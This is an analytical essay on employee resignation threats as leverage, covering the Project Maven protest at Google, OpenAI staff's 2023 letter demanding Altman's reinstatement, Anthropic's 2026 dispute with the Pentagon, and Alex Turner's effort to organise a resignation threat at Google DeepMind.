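The argument from adverse selection also applies differently to threats than to resignations. If a mass threat succeeds, everyone who made it stays, so there is no adverse selection. If it fails and they follow through, the office loses all its most principled people on the same day. Even if some back down, their superiors now know who they are. Someone who accepts Tabarrok's reasoning should therefore be much more willing to join a threat that will probably work than one that is mainly a gesture.

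### Whether generals should resign in protest

Many scholars of civil-military relations oppose resignations over policy by generals and admirals, even scholars who might accept them from a cabinet secretary. Officers command armed forces, so a threat by several of them to resign could look like the first step toward a coup. Presidents who feared such threats would have reason to promote officers for their political loyalty. Ordinary soldiers, who cannot simply quit, might take sides between their commanders and the president.

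In the Strategy Bridge article, Chiu agrees that officers should not resign over reasonable policy disagreements, and that the military should remain a stable profession while elected leaders come and go. But she thinks they should sometimes resign publicly when a president threatens the military's foundations. Her example is from 2019, when Trump pardoned Army officers convicted or accused of murder and intervened on behalf of Eddie Gallagher, a Navy SEAL. A court-martial had acquitted Gallagher of murder but convicted him of posing for a photograph with a corpse. Trump had the legal power to do this, but Chiu believes his actions appeared to condone war crimes and could discourage soldiers from reporting them.

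The secretary of the Navy and a SEAL admiral threatened to resign if Trump stopped the Navy from taking away Gallagher's trident pin, the badge of the SEALs. Neither resigned. The secretary's superiors fired him within days, and Gallagher kept the pin. The case is a poor test of whether threatening to resign gives officials leverage, because Trump needed nothing from either man except that they stop objecting.

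Chiu treats resignation as a form of speech, so she wants officers to explain why they are resigning. Lieutenant General Gregory Newbold cited family reasons when he retired in 2002, but four years later he said he regretted not having spoken out against the invasion of Iraq. Chiu also criticizes officers who think they are too valuable to leave, arguing that an institution that would collapse without one person has already failed.

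Chiu's position is harder to defend for military officers than for Justice Department officials. The Defense Department's law of war manual requires troops to refuse clearly illegal orders, so an officer who receives one should disobey it and need not resign. Resignation becomes an option mainly when an order is lawful but seems terrible, which is when an elected president has the strongest claim to obedience. The admirals of 1949 could also have invoked Chiu's standard, a threat to the institution's foundations, for their aircraft carrier. Her argument supports officers who leave and then speak, but gives much less support to officers who jointly tell a president in private that they will leave unless he changes his mind.

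### Which disagreements evidence could settle

Tabarrok and the people who resign disagree largely about facts: whether the replacements are worse, whether insiders can still block anything, and whether Congress or the public will respond. Researchers could compare what happened to disputed cases in similar offices where objectors left and where they stayed. Arendt and Luban disagree partly about how often staying ruins people's judgment. Luban's two biographies show that it does not always do so, but two unusual men are too few to show how often it does. The Supreme Court could decide in a single case whether subordinates share the president's immunity.

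Evidence would not settle some other disagreements, because they are about values. An official may be sure that a worse person will take over and still refuse to sign. Some utilitarians call this self-indulgent, because the official protects their own conscience while other people suffer the consequences. The philosopher Bernard Williams replied that people have deep moral commitments and are not just calculators of the best outcome. The democratic objection is also about values, since it concerns who should have the final say when the law is in doubt. Someone could be certain that a joint threat by the country's top generals would stop a disastrous but lawful order, and still believe that the generals should not make it.

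## Staff pressure at Google in 2018 and OpenAI in 2023

Employees of AI companies have changed their employers' decisions through petitions, resignations and threats to resign. In 2018, Google employees got the company to give up a Pentagon contract. In 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave unless the board reinstated the chief executive it had just fired, and the board gave way within five days of the firing. Neither campaign directly restrained a government. The Pentagon continued its program without Google, and the OpenAI dispute did not involve a government.

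### Project Maven

Project Maven was a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. According to KQED, Google's technology helped drones distinguish people from objects. *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018) noted that such analysis could improve the targeting of drone strikes.

In March 2018 the news site Gizmodo revealed Google's involvement. About 4,000 employees then signed a petition telling the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that "Google should not be in the business of war". They asked him to cancel the contract immediately and "enforce a clear policy" against such work, as quoted in *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract* (Gray, 2018). By mid-May about a dozen people had resigned. One told Gizmodo (2018) that they were "less and less impressed" with how the company was treating people's concerns. Employees had persuaded Google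 to reverse a decision before, when it banned explicit content on its blogging service in 2015, but Gizmodo knew of no earlier mass resignation there over a business decision.

On June 1 Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told employees that the company would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019, as Common Dreams (2018) reported. The petition's organizers emailed the signers that afternoon to celebrate. According to Bloomberg's *Google petition threatens Pentagon cloud contracts* (2018), their email added that Google "will not pursue similar DoD contracts". Their success was partial, because Google let the contract expire instead of canceling it.

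The petition did not commit anyone to leave, so this was not strictly a threat of mass resignation. The dozen resignations barely reduced Google's workforce of tens of thousands. They probably mattered mostly as a warning, because they showed that some objectors cared enough to give up well-paid jobs, and managers had to guess how many other signers might follow. Nobody can separate that effect from the effects of the petition itself and weeks of bad publicity.

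### How long Google's promises lasted

A week after Greene's announcement, Google published a set of AI principles. It ruled out weapons and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, under the heading "AI applications we will not pursue". This promise was narrower than the ban on military work that the petition had asked for, but it was public and stayed in place for years after the contract ended.

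Google deleted the list on February 4, 2025. Asked why, a spokesperson pointed to a blog post arguing that democracies should lead in developing AI (Love, Solon and Alba, *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*, 2025). The new text commits Google to due diligence so that its work will "align with user goals, social responsibility, and widely accepted principles of international law". The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025) called the new text's reference to human rights "almost meaningless". Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) noted that Pichai had attended President Trump's inauguration a few weeks earlier.

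The promise therefore lasted more than six and a half years, a substantial result for a petition and a dozen resignations. But Google had made the promise voluntarily and could withdraw it at will, and by 2025 the employees who had won it were in a weaker position. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, interviewed Laura Nolan, a former employee with the same surname who had resigned over Maven. She said that Google learned from the episode to crack down on internal communication. It closed many of its mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organizing harder. Layoffs across the industry had also reduced employees' bargaining power, and technology workers had never been well organized, because employers had usually treated them well. Management also had reason to avoid a repeat, because the Pentagon distrusted Google for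 years after 2018.

### The firing of Sam Altman

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was unusual in 2023 because a nonprofit board controlled the business and was supposed to put the company's public mission ahead of its investors' profits. On Friday, November 17, four of the six directors fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. They gave little public explanation beyond saying he had not been consistently candid with them.

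Fuller reasons for Altman's firing emerged later, many at a trial in the spring of 2026. Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, had sued the company for abandoning its charitable mission. The jury found that he had sued too late, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, but by then most of the people involved in the firing had testified. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the four directors, confirmed that he had written a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" (Fortune, 2026). Helen Toner, another of the four, had already given examples in a 2024 interview, which Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member* transcribed. She said the board learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, and that Altman had several times given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Bret Taylor, who became chair after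 the dispute, responded that a law firm's review had found that concerns about product safety were not the reason for the firing.

| Date in November 2023 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| Friday 17 | The board fires Altman and removes his co-founder Greg Brockman as a director; Brockman quits the company |
| Saturday 18 | A group at Altman's house plans a backup company called "Phoenix" |
| Night of Sunday 19 | The board names an outsider, Emmett Shear, as chief executive; Microsoft announces that it will hire Altman and Brockman |
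| Monday 20 | Employees publish their letter, and the number of signatures rises from about 500 to more than 700 |
| Night of Tuesday 21 | OpenAI announces that Altman will return |

In the letter, the employees called the directors "incapable of overseeing OpenAI" and demanded that the whole board resign and reinstate Altman. Otherwise, they wrote, they "may choose to resign", according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns*. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, according to South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. Sutskever signed too, although he had helped fire Altman three days earlier.

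At first the board was willing to test whether staff would really leave, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). It changed its mind within about a day. Of the four directors who had voted to fire Altman, only Adam D'Angelo stayed on the board.

### Why the board had to take the threat seriously

Resigning is usually expensive, so an employer has reason to doubt a threat to do it. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, removed most of that expense. Employees wrote in their letter that Microsoft "has assured us that there are positions for all OpenAI employees", as Gulf News reported. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he had worried about a mass exit and wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or joining Google or Musk. "We wanted to hang on to the band," he said, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft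 CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

Staying had also become less attractive. Employees had been about to sell some of their shares to investors at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, but Fortune (2023) judged the sale "as good as dead" without Altman. An employee who quietly stayed under Shear would probably have lost the proceeds anyway. In the earlier coordination example, an official lost more by resigning than by staying, but at OpenAI that difference had shrunk or even reversed.

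OpenAI employees could also see who had already signed, so they didn't have to guess whether enough colleagues would join, whereas a Justice Department lawyer might have to. They signed in a shared Google document, and so many opened it that it crashed, according to Brockman's account in Briefly's *OpenAI's president talks about the 5 chaotic days after Sam Altman's firing*.

Finally, the board could not have replaced the staff who threatened to leave. It would have needed hundreds of people, many with rare skills, whereas a president who wants an order signed needs only one willing person. Brookings' *Researchers United?* reports an AI specialist's estimate that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model.

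The threat was still partly a bluff. Sohail, citing a December 2023 Business Insider report, wrote that most employees did not want to work for Microsoft. Best of AI's summary of the same report added that Microsoft had promised only verbally to match their pay, and that some employees doubted it would. Typical packages included $2 million in equity over four years. But the threat could work even if the directors doubted that all 700 would move to Microsoft. If half of them had left for Microsoft, Google or a new company of Altman's, OpenAI would probably not have survived in any useful form.

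### How freely employees signed

Taylor later noted that over 95% of employees had asked for Altman's return, as though this showed their confidence in him. The testimony suggests that many of them asked because they wanted to keep the company together.

Sutskever said he signed to keep OpenAI from being destroyed. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety there, told the jury she feared employees would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. She thought Altman's return was the best way for OpenAI "to not disintegrate", according to a Business Insider report that SarkariForms reposted. Toner said people inside the company heard they had only two options: Altman's immediate return with a board of his choosing, or the company's destruction. She thought neither was inevitable, and the eventual settlement matched neither. Another former director, Tasha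 McCauley, testified that the board had heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup", according to Piedmont Exedra.

Toner also said that people were afraid of Altman because they had seen him retaliate against critics. She lost her board seat in the dispute, so she is not a neutral witness, but the Business Insider report also found that some employees had felt pressure to sign. Others signed despite the risk to themselves. Boris Power, a research manager, wrote that he had signed even though he would lose his visa if he resigned, according to a Wired article that AIPressRoom reposted.

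Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, was one of the few who refused to sign. OpenAI fired him the following spring, reportedly for leaking. He said the company told him that a major reason was a memo he had sent to directors about its poor security. According to his account in Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, a lawyer asked him before he was fired whether he was loyal to the company and what he had done during the board's dispute with Altman. OpenAI did not comment. His story makes the fear that Toner described easier to understand, but it does not prove that the company punished him for not signing, since he gives another reason himself.

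The visible list of names reassured people who wanted to sign and exposed anyone who had not signed. Once several hundred colleagues had signed and Altman looked likely to return, refusing was probably riskier than signing. The organizers of a conditional pledge could reduce this pressure by keeping the names secret until enough people had signed, though the signers would then have to trust the organizers' count.

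### A threat against the overseers

Justice Department officials threatened to resign in 2004 and 2021 to hold a president to legal limits, but OpenAI's employees used the same tactic to support a chief executive against the board responsible for supervising him.

Employees who had spent years building the company could fairly object when four directors put it at risk and barely explained why. Even Nadella could not get clear answers from them. But the directors had spent weeks collecting evidence about Altman, and most employees had seen none of it when they signed. The employees could judge what they would lose if OpenAI collapsed, but they were badly placed to judge whether the board was right about him.

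In practice, OpenAI's board could not dismiss the chief executive without the staff's consent. Toner and McCauley later wrote that self-governance like OpenAI's "will not suffice" even "with every advantage", according to Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members*. Campbell testified that the new directors did not have the same kind of safety experience as the old ones. A future board that wanted to restrain Altman would have to expect another letter from staff threatening to resign.

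### The safety researchers who left in 2024

Over the following months, the group of OpenAI researchers working on the long-term dangers of AI shrank from about 30 to about 16, according to Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance there and quit in April 2024 (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led the "superalignment" team's search for ways to control AI systems far more capable than people, left in May. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune (2024) was already questioning whether OpenAI's safety work was being severely weakened.

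"It's not been like a coordinated thing," Kokotajlo said. "I think it's just people sort of individually giving up." He could not speak for everyone's reasons, and the numbers are his own estimate. But his description matches Hirschman's example of a public school, where the most demanding parents leave one family at a time. None of the researchers is known to have set conditions for staying, so OpenAI never had to choose between keeping a decision and keeping a group of researchers.

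A joint threat might have failed anyway. Fourteen people are far fewer than 700, and in the short run OpenAI could ship products without research on future systems. Losing the researchers would still have done some harm because, as Goldman pointed out, work on long-term safety had produced some of the best methods for controlling existing models. But no investor was ready to hire all of them, and the company was already moving away from their work. It dissolved the superalignment team after Leike left and moved some of its members elsewhere. At the end of the year it also broke up Campbell's team, and by her account about half of the members left the company instead of taking other jobs there.

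OpenAI announced a safety and security committee in May 2024, the month Sutskever and Leike resigned, and in August it appointed Zico Kolter, a professor who works on AI security, to its board. The timing suggests that it wanted to answer the criticism, but nothing shows that the departures caused either step.

They had a clearer effect on the company's exit agreements. OpenAI had required departing employees to promise never to disparage the company, which made it hard to resign in protest and explain why. After the terms became public in May 2024, the company said it would stop enforcing them. In June a group of current and former employees called for stronger whistleblower protections. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found the group's specific allegations thin, and suggested that the agreements they had signed might be the reason.

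Several of those who left then took their objections to outside authorities. In April 2025 twelve former employees filed a brief in Musk's lawsuit. One of them, Todor Markov, declared that Altman had lied to employees about how much he knew of the exit agreements (Fortune, 2025). The same month, former employees asked California's attorney general to act against OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit company (Goldman, 2025, *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*). In May, following talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. Musk, through his lawsuit, and other critics had also pressed for this, so the former employees deserve only part of the credit. They had more influence as witnesses before officials with legal power over OpenAI than they had gained by leaving one at a time.

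## The Pentagon contracts of 2026 and an attempt to organise a threat at Google

In early 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI companies to let it use their models for anything the law allows. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, refused, and the Trump administration tried to cut it off from the whole government and every defense contractor. Google agreed, although one of its researchers, Alex Turner, had spent weeks trying to get the company's most valuable scientist to threaten to leave.

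### What the Pentagon demanded

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) is the fullest record of the Anthropic dispute and sets out the facts neither side contested. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms let the Pentagon use it for offensive cyber operations and for analyzing foreign intelligence. They did not allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine attacks people without a human deciding on each target.

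These two limits were only written terms. Anthropic could not see what the department typed into Claude and could not alter or switch off a model after delivering it. The department does not seem to have minded the limits at first. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

In the fall of 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed a new deployment, and the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". On January 9, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every AI contract include similar wording. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also argued that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise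 to follow the law would not prevent them. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday, February 27, to accept. If it did not, he would designate it a "supply chain risk" and stop it from working with the department, its partners or any other agency, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security, while the second treated it as essential.

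Amodei replied publicly on February 26 that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and declared that nobody who did business with the military could do business with Anthropic. He also said Anthropic would keep serving the department for up to six months. The formal designation was dated March 3. On March 4, Under Secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

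### How the courts have ruled

The department designated Anthropic under two statutes, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief, so the company has had to fight in two courts, which have reached opposite results.

| Statute behind the designation | Court | Position in November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal district court in California | Lin blocked it provisionally on March 26 and ruled it unlawful on August 27, along with Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors |
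| 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) | Three judges upheld it, two to one, on September 25; Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case |

Congress passed the first statute to address the risk that an adversary might sabotage a military computer system. The department's only justification was a four-page memorandum in which Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a war. In court, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other company's model and argued instead that it could not trust Anthropic after the company's criticism in the press. Lin found that officials had illegally punished the company for its speech and had denied it a chance to respond first.

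The majority on the D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the department. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the two judges thought the department had enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the statute does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

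Anthropic petitioned for a rehearing on October 13, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

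Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief on the government's side in Washington, made the government's best argument, and it does not depend on sabotage. He said that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but cannot expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Michael worried about such a veto because, he said, Anthropic's leaders had told him at a December meeting that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy, but a commander would have good reason to dislike even that arrangement. Thayer's argument supports keeping Anthropic out of military systems, which is roughly what the D.C. Circuit allowed. It gives much less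 support to Hegseth's order that a defense contractor stop buying Claude for its own unrelated work.

### What Anthropic's leaders risked and kept

Nobody at Anthropic resigned over the dispute. Its leaders refused on the company's behalf and kept their posts, so the losses fell mainly on the business. The department canceled its contracts with Anthropic. The company told the D.C. Circuit that it might lose hundreds of millions or billions of dollars in canceled contracts, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In April the judges declined to suspend the designation, describing the potential loss as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". After they upheld the designation in September, lawyers suggested that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, as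 Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reported.

Anthropic kept its two limits, but the government still wanted its products. In April White House officials talked with Amodei about working together on Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity skills. In May the government defended the designation in court while trying to work out how to adopt Mythos, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026) reported that the department nevertheless reaffirmed the designation on June 3.

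This outcome does not fit the game by Clark and colleagues, in which a government either gives way or lets the citizen leave. Amodei offered to leave, but Hegseth tried to make leaving ruinous, which he could not easily have done to an official who resigned. He probably also wanted other AI companies to see what could happen if they refused, since Lin concluded that the government wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic".

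Anthropic's refusal limited what the Pentagon could do with Claude under contract, but the department could still get AI from other companies. OpenAI announced an agreement on the day of the deadline and said that it protected the same two limits, though some analysts found wide loopholes in the wording. Michael later named eight companies, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, and said their new agreements supported "all lawful use cases".

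### Alex Turner's plan

Google was still negotiating when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, tried to stop Google from accepting the same terms. *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026), published in July, is a rare detailed record of an attempt to organise a resignation threat from scratch, but it is the organiser's own account, and he is angry about how the attempt ended.

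In January, federal officers killed Renee Good and Alex Pretti in Minneapolis, and Turner learned that Google sold cloud services to the immigration authorities. At first, his aim was to make the company stop. Google had already ignored a large petition about this, and he suspected that its executives had learned to withstand the usual forms of protest, so he ruled out sit-ins and strikes. He also ruled out mass resignation by ordinary staff, because he thought a few stars who are hard to replace drive the work in AI and Google "would not care about 100 random research engineers quitting". He thought that ten of the right people, or even one, might be enough.

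He had a second reason to keep the group small. He thought that if his plan relied on several senior people, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, could defeat it by offering only some of them retention bonuses of $15 million. Once a few accepted, the others would doubt that the rest would follow through, and would see no point in leaving alone. In terms of the earlier coordination example, the bonuses would lower everyone's estimate of p, the chance that enough colleagues join, without changing anyone's mind about the contract.

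Both judgments are plausible, but nobody tested them. Ordinary employees had helped end Google's part in Project Maven in 2018. Turner may have been right that their methods would no longer work, but he was comparing a tactic that had once succeeded with one that nobody had tried at Google.

Turner settled on one person, Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a co-leader of Gemini, its main AI model. Dean had been the company's thirtieth employee, and his colleagues revered him. He had publicly criticized the immigration authorities, and in 2018 he had signed a pledge to "neither participate in nor support" the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Turner reasoned that by signing the pledge, Dean had in effect already agreed to quit if Google accepted "all lawful use" terms.

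That reads a good deal into the pledge. Turner acknowledges that signing a contract that fails to rule out autonomous weapons is different from working on building them, but he rejects this defense. He argues that the company would be supplying its best AI to a military that wants such weapons, after signing away any right to restrict their use. Dean could have sincerely held either view, so the pledge was weaker evidence of what he would do than a promise to resign over this particular contract would have been.

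### Building support around Dean

Turner wrote to Dean in early February. Dean suggested emailing Pichai, DeepMind chief executive Demis Hassabis and the head of Google's cloud business. Turner emailed all three, but none replied. He then invited Dean to lunch, and Dean accepted.

Before they met, Hegseth issued his ultimatum to Anthropic. On February 26 Turner posted a message in DeepMind's internal discussion channel urging colleagues to "stand strong with Anthropic", and more than 125 people reacted with a heart. He wanted to make it harder for Google's leaders to stay silent and to show employees that others shared their discomfort. He noted who had reacted and approached them privately about a petition. Some later messages in the channel let people hint that they would leave over a deal while still being able to deny it.

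Turner addressed the petition to Dean, asking him to do everything in his power to stop any deal that crossed the two lines Anthropic had drawn. Turner hoped it would make Dean feel responsible for the outcome and show him that colleagues would support him. About 250 employees of DeepMind and Google's research division signed within a day or two. In the passages that became public, the signers ask Dean to act but do not commit to doing anything themselves.

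Turner also spoke to several senior employees, who signaled that they would take a firm stand with Pichai if Dean did. This was the closest he came to getting a conditional pledge, but it depended on Dean rather than on a certain number of people joining, and none of the others had agreed to act without him.

Turner also looked for help outside Google. When the ultimatum came, he was in Paris at a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. He asked the association's founder, Stuart Russell, who had campaigned against autonomous weapons for a decade, to support Anthropic publicly, hoping that DeepMind staff who respected Russell would take notice. Russell called the Pentagon's conduct an "extortion racket" from the stage, and the association's leaders told members that they would poll them on a statement. By Turner's account, they held no poll and made no statement.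 The interim director told him, among other things, that they needed more time to draft one and that joining the news cycle had "pros and cons".

On March 9 Dean publicly signed a legal brief in which employees of Google and OpenAI, writing in a personal capacity, supported Anthropic's case. Turner had helped to reach him, and recruited 8 of the 18 signers from DeepMind. Signing put Dean at odds with his company's silence, but the brief concerned the government's treatment of a competitor and gave Pichai no indication of what Dean would do if Google signed a Pentagon contract.

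### A demand that Google could meet

Turner expected that if Dean threatened to leave, Pichai would ask what it would take to keep him. Without a specific answer, Dean might accept vague assurances. Turner wanted him to be able to make a concrete proposal, as Robert Mueller had done with President Bush in 2004. Turner took vacation days to write 25 pages of contract terms and oversight rules, and got comments from experts in military and surveillance law.

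The framework had two main standards. Google's AI could not form part of a system that selects and attacks targets unless people had appropriate control over each engagement. A government also could not use it to turn bulk data into profiles of people whom that government was not already investigating. The framework still allowed uses in missile defense, logistics and research. If a customer insisted on "all lawful use", Google would ask for the legal memoranda explaining why the intended uses were lawful, and then decide case by case.

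A review body of seven senior employees, appointed by the chief scientist, would advise on contracts but could not block them. If Pichai overruled it, all of Google's AI staff would learn of this in a yearly report, which would make it hard to abandon the standards as quietly as Google had deleted its promises about weapons in 2025. Turner gave the cloud business two of the seven seats and limited any delay to ten days. He also included some provisions that he expected to trade away.

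He later conceded that the Pentagon would have refused these terms, so in practice Dean would have been asking Pichai to give up the contract. That is asking for much more than an advisory committee, and Pichai would presumably have realised this.

At the lunch on March 17, Turner suggested that Dean lead the review body, and Dean did not take up the idea. Turner declines to describe the rest of the conversation. On April 1, Turner messaged Hassabis directly about the framework, and Hassabis told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They passed him to subordinates, who liked the framework but warned that an answer would take months. As far as Turner knows, nobody finished the evaluation.

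Throughout March, senior managers assured him that Google's leaders shared his concerns and would not sign an "all lawful use" deal. The managers may well have believed this, but their assurances still made his organising harder, because few people will risk their jobs to stop a contract they do not expect the company to sign.

### Whether the dissent worried the Pentagon

The campaign had some effect outside the company. Turner quotes a March 18 news article, *Google Sits Pretty as A.I. Rivals Compete for Pentagon Favor*, which reported that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google. Two people familiar with the discussions attributed this to the 2018 Maven episode. A former official said the employees' brief had added to these concerns, and that some in the administration feared Google "could bow out again" even if it agreed to broad terms.

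This is reasonable evidence that staff dissent can make a government hesitate over a supplier eight years after the protest. Turner infers that he contributed to this hesitation, since he had brought in nearly half of DeepMind's signers and had encouraged Dean to sign. But the report rests on three or so anonymous sources describing the views of some officials, and the two sides reached a deal within six weeks. A customer who fears that a supplier will back out can also insist on a contract that gives the supplier less say. Google's terms would suit such a customer, though nobody has shown that the department insisted on them for that reason.

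### The contract Google signed

In the last days before the deal, more than 600 employees signed a letter asking Pichai to refuse all classified AI work. Turner signed it, although he thought that refusing all such work was the wrong limit to set. On April 27 the press reported that Google had signed the deal, and Turner found out from a group chat at 11:45 p.m.

The contract allows the Pentagon to use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose", according to a press report Turner quotes. The parties agree that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But Google gets no right to control or veto lawful government decisions, and it must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. Turner considers the "should not" wording unenforceable and the terms weaker than OpenAI's.

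Google's managers told staff that selling access to its commercial models, on "industry-standard practices and terms", was a responsible way to support national security. In an interview, Hassabis defended working with governments, saying that the world had become more dangerous, that nobody could take the success of democratic values for granted, and that Google's principle had always been that benefits must substantially outweigh the risk of harm. Turner makes one point in reply that is hard to answer, which is that under these terms Google will often not know what the military is doing with its AI, and so has little basis for weighing those benefits and risks.

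Google's internal checks still had some value, however. In February the company had dropped out of a $100 million Pentagon competition to develop voice-controlled drone swarms. It officially cited a lack of resources, but Bloomberg News saw records showing that it withdrew after an ethics review. Reviewers could object to the drone swarms because they knew what the product was for, which is less clear in a general contract for classified work.

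### How much of this rests on Turner

Turner does not quote other people's private messages without permission, and he warns readers that they cannot verify his descriptions of private conversations and should weigh them accordingly. He criticises Dean, Hassabis and Russell but includes no response from them. Other evidence supports the public parts of his account but not the parts that matter most for judging the threat.

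| Part of the story | Evidence besides Turner's word |
| --- | --- |
| The petition to Dean | The New York Times reported it and quoted from it |
| The employees' brief for Anthropic | The court docket that the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reproduces lists a brief from Google and OpenAI staff |
| Pentagon officials' wariness of Google | Press report with anonymous sources |
| The contract's terms | Press report |
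| Senior employees' offer to back Dean | None |
| What Dean said at lunch | None, and Turner withholds most of it |
| Hassabis's request for an evaluation, and what became of it | None |
| Managers' assurances that Google would not sign | None |

### Who left afterwards

Turner resigned over the deal. He had no other job lined up, and says he declined an approach from OpenAI's safety team. When he published his essay, the only other person he knew of who had left for the same reason was René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Google's Android system, who said management had "lost its moral compass".

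Dean left in August, with three colleagues, to found an AI company. He said that Pichai had tried over several meetings to keep them, but that they wanted the fun and freedom of a startup. Nothing public connects his departure to the Pentagon contract. In a note added to his essay, Turner praised Dean for honoring the 2018 pledge but admitted that he had no information about Dean's motive. The episode supports one of Turner's assumptions, since Pichai evidently thought Dean was worth considerable effort to keep, but it does not show that Pichai would have given up a Pentagon contract to keep him.

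In October Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind in London, resigned in protest at Google's military work for the United States and Israel. Biddle interviewed her for *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (2026). Liguori joined in 2023 to work on routing electricity more efficiently, and began to doubt the company when she learned about its contract with Israel. The day after the Pentagon deal became public, she stopped working for a while, using sick leave and vacation days. In her resignation letter she urged colleagues to "stay human" and wrote that she no longer expected the technology to do more good than harm.

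Turner, Mayrhofer and Liguori left at different times after Google had signed, and none is known to have set conditions for staying beforehand. They resigned in protest, as the prosecutors in the Eric Adams case did, but more slowly and with less publicity.

### Where the threat failed to form

The plan seems to have stalled with Dean. Turner believes that Dean never threatened to leave, because otherwise the contract would contain at least one binding concession. This assumes that such a threat would have worked. Dean might have made one privately, lost the argument and stayed on for a few months, and outsiders would have seen the same thing. The simpler explanation is that he never made a threat, but the contract's terms cannot prove it.

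The plan was fragile because it depended on one person. If several senior employees were willing to confront Pichai alongside Dean, Turner could have asked them to commit to one another, with the threat taking effect once, say, any five had joined. He does not describe trying this. Retention bonuses gave him a serious reason to avoid a larger group, but he could have reduced that risk somewhat by having people sign their names, so that anyone who took the money would have had to break a promise to colleagues. After the lunch, he took the framework to Hassabis and the policy staff as a proposal on its merits, without anyone threatening to resign, so they could put it off without consequence.

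Pichai could see from the petition and the letter that hundreds of employees objected, but as far as is known the signers did not say in either document that anyone would resign. Dean would have easily found another job, but most of the signers had no job offer comparable to the one Microsoft made to OpenAI's staff in 2023.

Timing also hurt the effort. Unlike the Justice Department's leaders in January 2021, Turner never knew when the decision would come and never got a reply from the man who would make it. His colleagues could put off committing themselves because the deal always seemed some way off, and most learned of it only when it was done.

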